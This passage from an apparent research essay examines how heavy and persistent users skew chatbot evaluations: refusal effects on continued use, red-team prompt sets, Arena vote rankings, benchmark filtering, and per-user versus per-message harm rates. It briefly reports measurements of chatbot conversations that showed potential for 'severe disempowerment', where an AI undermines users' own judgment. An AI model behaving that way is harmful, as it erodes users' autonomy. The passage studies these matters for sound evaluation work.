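The data cover 15 models and 354,127 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some WildChat models appear twice, once in a sample of general traffic and once in a larger "risk-enriched" sample of conversations above the risk threshold. The estimate was precise enough for 13 of the 19 combinations of model and sample. The last column of the table gives the share of conversations from addresses that appear more than once in the sample.

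| Model | Sample | Effect of a refusal on continuing, in points (95% interval) | From repeat addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | unknown |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | unknown |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | unknown |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | unknown |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 44% |
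| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 59% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risk-enriched | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risk-enriched | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risk-enriched | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risk-enriched | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | 76% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risk-enriched | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 88% |
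| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risk-enriched | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 93% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risk-enriched | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 92% |

In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six estimates are compatible with no effect. Some of the smaller effects depend on which automatic judge labels the refusals. When Kireyev used a different one, the estimate for Vicuna-13b shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the three GPT-4 estimates remained large.

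Most refused conversations end at the refusal, but many would have ended there anyway. Kireyev's calculations of how much labelling error the results could withstand imply both rates for the seven cases with a clear effect. Between 77% and 93% of refused conversations stopped at once, and between 66% and 90% would have stopped even if the model had answered. The invented example in the last section, where every refusal ended a conversation and every answer led to four more turns, therefore exaggerates a real effect. Requests that the old model refused should still be somewhat more common in a sample of last turns, like the one in the WildChat test, than in a sample of all turns.

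### What repeat users did to the estimates

With the same version of GPT-4o, each refusal reduced continuation by 7.6 points on general traffic but only 2.9 on risk-enriched traffic. Kireyev concludes that how much a refusal reduces continuation depends partly on who is using the model. That is plausible, but these two figures are weak evidence for it. If the two samples are independent, the difference of 4.7 points is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimated reduction was instead larger on risk-enriched traffic, though neither estimate differs clearly from zero.

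The decline across GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, is ambiguous for a similar reason. Each release was used in a different period by a different group of 3,700 to 4,500 addresses, so the decline could come from changes in the models or in their users.

GPT-3.5-turbo is the clearest example of how repeat users can distort an estimate. Its estimate of +8.2 would mean that refusals made people more likely to continue. The sample contains 29,936 conversations from 10,130 addresses, and three quarters of them come from addresses that appear more than once. When people in this sample wrote again after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated the request or pressed harder for it. These messages count as continued use, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone was satisfied.

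Kireyev also ran a simpler analysis that pairs each refused conversation with a very similar answered one, which gave +7.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo. In the three largest risk-enriched samples, including this one, 77–84% of the pairs joined two conversations from the same address, so the analysis mostly compared people with themselves. When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different addresses, the estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo fell to +1.9, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. The estimated loss grew from 11.9 to 27.6 points for one version of GPT-4-Turbo and from 3.8 to 10.1 for the other. The new pairs were less alike, so the sizes are hard to compare, but all three estimates moved in the direction we would expect if persistent users hide part of the loss caused by refusals.

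Repeat users also made the GPT-3.5-turbo estimate of +8.2 look far more certain than it was. Treating all conversations as independent gives an interval from +6.0 to +10.3, which seems to show a clear positive effect. Clustering, which allows for similarities between conversations from the same address, makes the standard error 6.55 times as large. By that measure, the sample is about as informative as 700 unrelated conversations. Clustering widens the interval but doesn't change the estimate, which still counts every conversation equally.

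### Persistent users in red-team sets

An evaluator who collects risky prompts from a log collects these repeated attempts too. Suppose a set of 100 harmful requests includes one from each of 50 people and 50 versions of the same request from one persistent user. A model refuses 90% of the first group's requests and 60% of the persistent user's. Because half the requests come from one person, the model's refusal rate is 75% when each request counts equally but 89% when each of the 51 people counts equally.

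Evaluators often remove near-duplicate prompts. They typically turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then drop any prompt too similar to one already in the set. This works well against scripts and exact copies. If 30 of the persistent user's 50 prompts are near-copies of one another, removing the extras leaves 21. The refusal rate rises from 75% to 81%, closer to the per-user figure, but that user still supplies 30% of the set.

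Near-duplicate removal can also discard evidence that many people make the same request. Suppose 30 of the other 50 people had sent the same widely shared prompt. The method would reduce their 30 prompts to one as well. The persistent user would then have 21 of the remaining 42 prompts, still half the set.

Kireyev's data show both kinds of repetition. Kireyev calculated each estimate's uncertainty in three ways: treating conversations as independent, grouping near-duplicate prompts, and grouping conversations by address. If all the repetition came from people resending the same text, the last two methods should give similar results.

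| Width of the 95% interval, in points (risk-enriched samples) | Independent | Grouped by near-duplicate prompt | Grouped by address |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.3 | 15.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

For the first three models, grouping by address widens the interval more than grouping by prompt does, so conversations from one address resemble each other in ways that go beyond near-duplicate prompts. This may be because a persistent user rewords a request or reacts to every refusal in the same way. For GPT-4o, grouping by prompt widens the interval more, which suggests that different addresses often sent the same text. These results show that keeping one copy of each prompt is different from keeping one prompt per user. They are only indirect evidence about near-duplicate removal,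 though, because the widths measure uncertainty in the effect of refusals rather than bias in a red-team score.

Choosing prompts by past failures creates a further bias, which near-duplicate removal cannot undo. Suppose an earlier model gives an unsafe reply to a certain prompt with probability $p$, and the log contains $n$ independent attempts. If the evaluator keeps every prompt that failed at least once, this one enters the set with probability

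$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This has the same form as the chance that a user appears in a short log. If $p$ is 10%, a prompt sent once has a 10% chance of entering the set, and a prompt that one user sent ten times has a 65% chance. Removing duplicates afterwards leaves one copy, but the persistent user's prompt was still 6.5 times as likely to enter the set. An evaluator with user identifiers can avoid this by picking one attempt per user at random before looking at which attempts failed. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so the best anyone outside the project can do is group similar prompts.

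Selecting failures also makes the earlier model look worse than it is. In the example, the old model failed on every attempt the evaluator selected, but it would fail on only 10% of new attempts at the same prompt. A new model that also fails 10% of the time would therefore appear to have fixed 90% of the problem. To avoid this, the evaluator should run the old model again on the finished set, as OpenAI does when it reports Challenging Prompts results for earlier models. Even then, the set favours models whose weaknesses differ from those that shaped it. For a similar reason, OpenAI expected earlier models to refuse less often on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, because attackers had designed the prompts to work against those models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

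Persistent users are a risk, so a safety evaluation shouldn't simply remove them. But how often their prompts appear in a log is a poor measure of that risk. The GPT-6 Astra card also reports a direct test of persistence, in which automated attackers make up to $n$ attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, the model would pass 99% of the time against one attempt but only 61% against 50. The refusal rate on a log-based set with 50 copies of the same request would be 99% in both cases.

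## Preference votes and benchmark sets drawn from logs

A person who votes fifty times on a comparison website has fifty times the influence of a person who votes once, unless the site corrects for it. Benchmark prompts drawn from a log start with a similar imbalance, and each filter used to build the benchmark then increases or reduces it.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena and several similar sites rank models with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method that infers each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. Each model has a score $\theta$, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

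$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, write out how Chatbot Arena fits these scores. The fit maximises a sum with one term per vote, the logarithm of the probability of that voter's choice. Suppose voter $v$ cast $n_v$ votes, and $\bar\ell_v(\theta)$ is the average of that person's terms. Grouping the sum by voter gives

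$$\sum_v n_v\,\bar\ell_v(\theta)$$

Each voter's weight is therefore their number of votes, $n_v$. Dividing each vote by $n_v$ would give every voter equal weight.

Sites usually convert the scores to the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With only two models, the gap is $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is A's share of the votes.

In a hypothetical example, 90 people vote once each and prefer A 60% of the time, while 10 people vote 50 times each and prefer A 40% of the time. The heavy voters are 10% of the people but cast 85% of the votes.

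- Per vote: (90 × 60% + 500 × 40%) / 590 = 43%, which puts A 49 points behind
- Per voter: (90 × 60% + 10 × 40%) / 100 = 58%, which puts A 56 points ahead

The two answers are 105 points apart. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard, built from votes in the company's own chat application, in which only 120 points separate the first of 13 models from the last. The invented tastes probably differ more sharply than real ones. As with failure rates, the distortion depends on the covariance between how much people vote and what they prefer.

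With more than two models, heavy voters also affect models they have never judged. If they often prefer C to D, C's score rises, which raises the score of any model that has beaten C.

### Who votes on Chatbot Arena

The site became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. In August 2024 its operators released a log of votes that includes a hashed identifier for each voter, derived from a network address. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million blind votes from this log, cast under 491,867 identifiers, an average of 3.7 votes each.

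Most of the analysis uses the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of these votes, an average of roughly 55 to 70 each, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else. The votes are less concentrated than conversations in WildChat, where 0.2% of addresses accounted for 21% of the total. Shared and changing addresses distort both counts.

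Heavy voters are somewhat more likely to say that both answers are bad, an option voters have besides choosing a winner or a tie. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of models in the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to choose this option. Dropping the most active 1% of voters lowered its overall share from 17.1% to 16.7%, which implies that those voters chose it 18–19% of the time. The measured distortion for this outcome is therefore small, at 0.4 points.

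Voters also became stricter over time. On the same unchanged pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and it rose by a similar amount when Chen and colleagues compared each identifier only with itself over time. But in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the period as at the start. So choices between two answers are steadier than judgments of whether an answer is good enough. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether heavy and light voters would rank the models in the same order.

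Other sites report less concentration, though some of their figures are more reliable than others. On Scale AI's Showdown, about 60% of participants had voted in three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 votes each cast 95.3% of the total. These counts are more reliable than counts of addresses because Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person one account.

*3D Arena* (2025), which describes a site for comparing computer-generated 3D models, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users. The median user cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2. The paper cites these figures, and the fact that only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, as evidence of broad engagement rather than dominance by a few "super voters". But the published figures imply that those 300 or so people cast at least 12% of all votes and could have cast as much as 65%. A site should therefore also publish the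 share of votes cast by its heaviest users.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm that the ranking changed. The method can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers below.

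| Source of votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena was enough to move one version of GPT-4 above another that had been narrowly ahead. In those votes, the version that moved up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and surprising results like these move a Bradley–Terry score most. MT-bench was much more robust, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

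This is a worst case, and removing two random votes would almost never matter. Huang and colleagues studied individual votes, not voters. But a voter among Chatbot Arena's most active 1% contributes dozens of votes, so one person could plausibly decide which of two nearly tied models comes first. Deliberate manipulation takes more votes, but still not many. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which injecting a few hundred votes into 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

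Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst positions consistent with the confidence intervals. This helps readers see near-ties, but it doesn't correct for a consistent difference in taste between heavy and light voters, which would shift the centre of the interval.

LMArena's own analysis, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, comes closest to measuring how repeated voting affects a leaderboard. Since the site's redesign in May 2025, people who vote can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models and vote again. About 70% of the votes analyzed were the first in their session, and one session reached 118 votes. Counting all votes instead of only first votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

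Persistent voters are only one possible reason for the change, because later votes also involve longer conversations, and both new models receive the previous winner's reply as context. LMArena found that Gemini models' performance fell less in later rounds when the preceding reply came from another Gemini model, so context explains part of the change. For its statistics on topics and languages, LMArena kept one vote per session to avoid over-representing long sessions, but its leaderboard counts every vote.

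### What the operators correct for

Arena reweights its votes to correct for how often each model appears, but not for how often each person votes. The site shows new and leading models more often than others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever probability the operators set for showing each model.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies a weighting of this kind to Arena data, dividing each vote by the share of votes that compare the same two models. The invented case has only one pair of models, so this method would give all 590 votes the same weight, and A would still be 49 points behind.

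Other safeguards reduce heavy voters' influence indirectly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, credits the site with bot protection, removal of duplicate prompts and a limit on votes per IP address. A vote limit can help a great deal. If each person in the invented case could cast at most five votes, A would win 53% of them and lead by 20 points. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. This filter targets arbitrary voting, so a heavy voter with consistent tastes would presumably pass it.

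Arena's operators have replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, mainly about companies that test several private versions of a model before release. They estimate that this testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argue that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. That is a good answer for an advantage that comes from picking a lucky version, but it would not work for size bias, which does not shrink as votes accumulate. Arena tells visitors that more voting makes the leaderboard "more reliable and representative". More votes do make it more reliable, but not necessarily more representative.

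In May 2026, Arena made a change that may have increased the influence of heavy users. It had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chat sessions into comparisons, and in May it started counting those votes. People who chat more will tend to receive more of these comparisons. Arena reports that the new votes involve longer and harder prompts and more programming. It added corrections for voters' preference for the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies, but neither correction adjusts for the number of votes a person casts.

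Outsiders have trouble testing whether any of this matters. The 2024 log identifies voters, but the Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not, and the paper warns that one person may have cast many of the votes. LMArena's 2025 release has session identifiers, so an analyst can count each session once but not each person.

One alternative is to estimate each voter's reliability along with each model's strength. *am-ELO* (2025) gives each annotator a parameter for how reliably they favour the stronger model, and treats a negative value as a sign of inconsistent or arbitrary voting. This should help against careless voters. But the same votes determine which model counts as stronger, so if heavy voters dominate the ranking, people with different tastes could look unreliable.

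### Studies that recruit their voters

A study can avoid most of the problem by deciding in advance whom to ask. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants where all three work. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then compared them on five measures. People could take part more than once, but the study's 119,890 judgments came from about 24,000 comparisons, an average of just over one per person.

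Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. They over-represented small groups so that each group would have enough people for its own ranking, then weighted the overall ranking to match census data.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in Britain, it fell from second to tenth. If heavy voters on a public site are mostly young, its ranking will favour the models young people prefer, however many votes the site collects.

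Limiting each person's influence isn't enough to make a sample representative. Showdown has few heavy voters, but its voters have a median age of 31 and more than half hold an advanced or professional degree. Census weights adjust a sample to match the adult population, including people who hardly use chatbots, rather than the users of a particular service. They also can't remove differences between people who take paid surveys and people of the same age, ethnicity and politics who don't.

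PRISM, an earlier dataset by Kirk and colleagues (2024), also collected preferences from a demographically diverse group. The ranking software LMArena released includes an example that uses PRISM to study voting patterns, so the operators already have tools for comparing groups of voters.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a different way to combine votes. Each sampled user makes a small number of comparisons, and the method is designed to include every large group's favourite model at the top of the list. This protects minorities whose preferences averaging would hide. But the method assumes that users are drawn from the population of interest, so it would need a sample of people rather than a log of votes.

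### Votes and reactions as training data

Developers also train models on preferences, and those models can learn the imbalance. Arena has used millions of live votes to train a reward model, which scores a reply by how much people are likely to like it. The company reports that this model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models acting as judges.

A standard reward model, like a Bradley–Terry fit, minimises its average error over votes, so someone who votes fifty times counts fifty times as much as someone who votes once. If the votes used to test the model have the same imbalance, its accuracy on them would not reveal the problem. The model may still learn different preferences for different kinds of prompt, which would reduce the distortion where heavy and light users ask for different things.

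Developers publish little about who presses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ordinary chatbots. A user's share of these ratings depends on how many replies they receive and what fraction of them they rate. In the main invented log, heavy users account for 800 of the 980 turns. They would supply 90% of the ratings if they rated replies twice as often as light users did, and 69% if they rated them half as often.

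Showdown asks users for comparisons at intervals during their chats, so it depends less on them volunteering opinions. Users can still decline, and those who chat more probably receive more requests.

Voters became stricter towards the same models over time, so Chen and colleagues warn that labels of acceptable and unacceptable replies in training data mean different things in different months. A developer who pools several years of votes would combine labels given under different standards and by different mixes of users.

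Some evaluators now infer preferences from what users do. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, uses signals such as file downloads, expressions of disapproval and retries to rank models that carry out multi-step tasks. Users don't have to vote, so the data include people who never give feedback.

Two recent changes to Arena's scores raise the question of which unit to average over. Until September 2026, Arena's steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The score now covers every reply Arena can judge. In October, Arena also replaced a measure of how quickly models recover from command-line errors with the number of failures per command. Both new scores reward avoiding mistakes. But if Arena averages over all replies or commands, long sessions will count more than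 short ones.

### How filters change whose prompts survive

A benchmark built from a log usually keeps only a small fraction of the prompts. *WildBench* filtered WildChat conversations by length, removed near-duplicates and dropped tasks that language models rated as easy. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* built Arena-Hard by grouping prompts by topic, using a language model to score them on qualities such as complexity and specificity, and sampling from the topics that scored higher.

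Newer filters are stricter. Arena Expert, which the site introduced in November 2025, keeps only 5.5% of prompts, while Arena classes about a third of prompts as hard. K-Bench does not select prompts for difficulty.

If user $i$ wrote $n_i$ prompts and a share $s_i$ of them passes a filter, $n_i s_i$ of that user's prompts remain. A filter therefore keeps users' relative weights unchanged only if every user's prompts pass at the same rate.

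The main invented log, with 90 opening messages from light users and 100 from heavy users, can illustrate each step. Suppose a length filter removes a third of the light users' messages and a tenth of the heavy users' as too short. A difficulty filter then keeps a quarter of the light users' remaining messages and half of the heavy users'. Next, the evaluator removes a third of the heavy users' remaining prompts because they are near-copies. Finally, the evaluator sorts the prompts that are left by topic and takes one from each topic. The light users' prompts fall into two common topics, while each heavy user has a separate specialist topic.

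| Step (invented log) | Prompts from 90 light users | Prompts from 10 heavy users | Heavy users' share | Weight of a heavy user relative to a light one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening messages | 90 | 100 | 53% | 10 |
| After the length filter | 60 | 90 | 60% | 13.5 |
| After the difficulty filter | 15 | 45 | 75% | 27 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 15 | 30 | 67% | 18 |
| One prompt per topic | 2 | 10 | 83% | 45 |

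The pass rates are invented, but the behavior of heavy users suggests that their prompts would pass filters for length and difficulty more often. Long-term WildChat users are less likely to send bare requests, and Copilot's heavy users ask more about programming. In a service where junior staff send the most messages, a difficulty filter could instead remove a larger share of heavy users' prompts.

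When Chen and colleagues removed frequently repeated prompts, 9% of the votes disappeared and the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 17.1% to 17.7%. Removing the most active 1% of voters had lowered that share to 16.7%. The two corrections moved the result in opposite directions, so removing duplicates cannot replace limiting each person's influence, as was also the case with red-team prompts.

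### Equal topics and equal people

Topic clustering is the step most easily mistaken for a correction. If a benchmark takes the same number of prompts from each of $G$ topics, user $i$'s expected share of it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{n_{ig}}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of prompts on topic $g$ and $n_{ig}$ is the number that user $i$ wrote. A person who wrote one of a thousand prompts on a popular topic gets a thousandth of that topic's share. A person who wrote every prompt on an obscure topic gets all of it.

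Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each of 250 topics, so a person who wrote every prompt in one topic would supply 0.4% of the benchmark. If its 200,000 source prompts came from people who wrote an average of 3.7 each, like the voters in the 2024 log, that would be more than 200 times what each person would supply if everyone contributed equally. This calculation is hypothetical and isn't based on who wrote Arena-Hard's actual prompts.

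Weighting topics equally is different from weighting people equally, even if everyone wrote one prompt. If 90 people ask about travel and 10 about chemistry, a benchmark with the same number of prompts from each topic gives each person who asked about chemistry nine times the weight of each person who asked about travel. An evaluator may want this, because a model's weakness in chemistry would otherwise be hard to detect. But the average score then measures how well the model does on a typical topic rather than for a typical user.

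Clustering can also reduce a heavy user's weight. In WildChat's first release, fiction requests from at most about 200 people made up over a quarter of the English conversations. If those requests all fell into one topic out of 250, their combined share would drop to 0.4% or less. If the clustering algorithm gave each long-running story its own topic, the same people could fill dozens of topics. The result depends on how finely the algorithm divides the prompts, and nobody can determine it from the list of topics without knowing who wrote the prompts.

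A benchmark that agrees with a public leaderboard may still give heavy users extra weight. LLM Stats' *Arena Hard* reports a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark's results and human preference rankings. If those rankings come from Arena's votes, both the benchmark and the rankings give heavy users extra weight, so they could agree closely and still differ from a ranking that counts each person once.

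## Choosing which rate to report and weighting to it

Before correcting for heavy users, an evaluator must decide whose experience the score should describe. A usage log can supply a count of bad replies, an average over people, or a count of people who got at least one bad reply. These numbers can move in opposite directions when a model or its use changes. If the log records how much each user wrote, the evaluator can estimate the chosen rate by weighting a random sample of turns, with some loss of precision.

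### Total exposure

Social media companies faced this choice before chatbot developers did. Facebook (2019) reports *prevalence*, the share of all content views that go to content breaking its rules, and compares it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Facebook calls this "a good thing", because content does harm by being seen.

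Pinterest measures the same quantity every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. If item $j$ received $C_j$ views on a given day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it breaks a policy and 0 otherwise, prevalence is

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_jY_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

This measure is size-biased by design. The per-turn rate is the equivalent for a chatbot, where each reply normally has one reader. It would help an operator decide, for example, how many reviewers to hire.

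The weakness of the per-turn rate is that harmless use dilutes it. If everyone sends twice as many messages and the extra ones are all trivial, the rate halves even though the same people get the same bad replies.

Arturo Bejar, a former safety manager at Facebook, raised a related objection before a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). He said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, answers reports of harm by citing a narrow definition of prevalence. In a company survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Bejar wants companies to publish the percentage of teenagers affected each quarter.

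Only part of this dispute is about units. Prevalence measures violations of company policy, while the survey measures experiences that teenagers found unwanted. Bejar says that well over 90% of the problems people reported when he worked at Facebook broke no rule. Recalculating prevalence per person would still have missed those problems. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Meta replied that such surveys are one part of its safety work and have led to new features such as warnings on comments.

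### Typical users and people affected

The per-user rate describes what happens to a typical person. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, call its medical equivalent inference about "a typical member of a typical cluster". Someone deciding whether to try a service would want this rate, and so would a developer claiming that a new model is better for most people.

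But the per-user rate gives someone who sends two messages as much influence as someone who relies on the service every day. Suppose the model in the invented log failed on 5% of the heavy users' turns and never failed for light users. The per-turn rate would be 4.1%, but the per-user rate would be only 0.5%, even though each of the ten heavy users would encounter four failures every four weeks.

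For severe harms, whether a user is affected at all may matter more than how often, which favours reporting the share of users affected. If a user sends $N$ turns and each fails independently with probability $p$, that user is affected with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. In the invented log, this probability is 9.8% for light users and 55% for heavy users, even though heavy users have the lower failure rate per turn. Across all users it is 14.3%.

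This share rises with use, so a better model can appear to do more harm if people use it more.

| Invented log, four weeks | Per-turn rate | Per-user rate | Share of users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As defined | 1.7% | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Everyone writes twice as much | 1.7% | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| Twice as much, with a fifth fewer failures per turn | 1.4% | 3.7% | 20.8% |

The last row shows a real increase in the number of people harmed, and an operator should know about it. But it is a poor reason to prefer the old model, because the increase comes entirely from people writing more.

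The share also depends on the length of the period, and converting a weekly figure into a monthly one requires knowing how many people are affected repeatedly. If the same teenagers received unwanted advances every week, Bejar's 13% would also be the figure for four weeks. If different teenagers received them each week, the figure would be 52%, and if every teenager had an independent 13% chance each week, it would be 43%. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts views and viewers of popular posts separately, so someone who looks at the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but one viewer.

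### OpenAI's figures per user and per message

OpenAI has published both per-user and per-message rates for signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users. These rates describe what users write rather than how well the model replies, but the same arithmetic applies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it estimated 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages.

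The two percentages are linked by how much people write. If users send $m$ messages a week on average, a share $s$ of users is flagged, and a share $r$ of messages is flagged, then the average flagged user has

$$k=\frac{m\,r}{s}$$

flagged messages. OpenAI's post does not give $m$, but a study of ordinary ChatGPT accounts does. In July 2025, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the service. Chatterji and colleagues put this at 700 million users sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. For psychosis or mania, $k$ is then 26 × 0.01 / 0.07, or roughly four messages a week.

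Rounding makes this estimate very uncertain. A published 0.01% could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, and 0.07% anywhere from 0.065% to 0.075%, so $k$ could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.9. Rounding matters less for emotional attachment, where $k$ is about five and could range from 4.1 to 6.2. Both estimates assume that people wrote about as much in October as in July.

Even so, flagged messages are clearly concentrated among certain users. If each flagged message about psychosis or mania had come from a different person, about 0.26% of users would have been flagged, well above the actual 0.07%. The message rate alone could not have shown this concentration or how many people to plan for, which is about 490,000 at 0.07% of 700 million weekly users. News coverage such as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* led with the per-user figures, which are the right ones for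 counting people.

The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain *explicit or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Because the message figure uses a broader definition, the ratio of the two would reflect that difference as well as how concentrated these messages are among users. The categories also overlap, so adding their user shares would count some people twice.

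False alarms affect the user figure more than the message figure. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases. Suppose its classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000, and one flagged message were enough to count its sender as a flagged user. That would add 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages, a tenth of the published 0.01%. It could add up to 0.026 points to the share of users, more than a third of the published 0.07%, because any of a person's roughly 26 messages a week could set off a false alarm.

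Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for a prevalence rate. The analyst subtracts the false positive rate $f$ from the measured rate, then divides by $r-f$, where $r$ is now the share of true cases that the classifier detects. With the invented false positive rate above and a detection rate of 80%, a measured 0.010% becomes 0.011%. This formula cannot correct the share of users directly, because a user's chance of a false positive depends on how much they write.

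Anthropic reports a per-conversation rate for a different harm, *severe disempowerment*, where an AI shapes someone's beliefs, values or actions so much that it undermines their own judgment. Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 showed potential for this harm, depending on the subject. Anthropic points out that even a very low rate affects many people when so many use AI. It also found that these patterns mostly involve people who return repeatedly for guidance on personal decisions. The number of people affected is therefore smaller than the number of conversations, but a per-conversation rate cannot show how much smaller.

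### Stating the unit in advance

Published figures often leave the unit unclear. Chatterji and colleagues mainly analysed a random selection of messages, yet their abstract says that three topics account for nearly 80% of *conversations*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same study, describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations but gives some results as shares of messages. If tutoring conversations run longer than lookups, for example, their shares of messages will differ from their shares of conversations.

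Medical researchers now have a convention for avoiding this. Some trials randomise whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or schools, and their results depend on whether each person or each cluster counts equally. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, ask investigators to state which they mean when defining the effect they want to estimate. In their hypothetical example, a treatment has an effect of 5 in two clusters of 10 people and an effect of 1 in two clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if each person counts equally and 3 if each cluster does.

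The framework leaves the choice to investigators by design. Its worked examples average over patients for a trial of blood transfusions and over clusters for a trial of disinfecting hospital rooms.

Evaluators of chatbots, too, should state the unit before they see the results, since they could otherwise pick the more flattering rate. The main figure should be the per-turn rate for a claim about the service as a whole and the per-user rate for a claim about users' experience. For a serious harm, evaluators should also report the share of users affected, the period covered, and the average amount of use. The per-conversation rate is harder to justify as a main figure because it depends on where conversations are split, but it suits tasks that usually take exactly one conversation.

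Reporting both the per-turn and the per-user rate takes little extra work once the log records how much each person wrote, and a large gap between them indicates that heavy and light users have different experiences. Publishing the full distribution of per-user rates tells readers more. Phang and colleagues did this for emotional cues, plotting each heavy user's share of flagged conversations, sorted from lowest to highest. The plot showed a small group of users with the highest shares, which an average would have hidden.

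### Weighting a sample to the chosen rate

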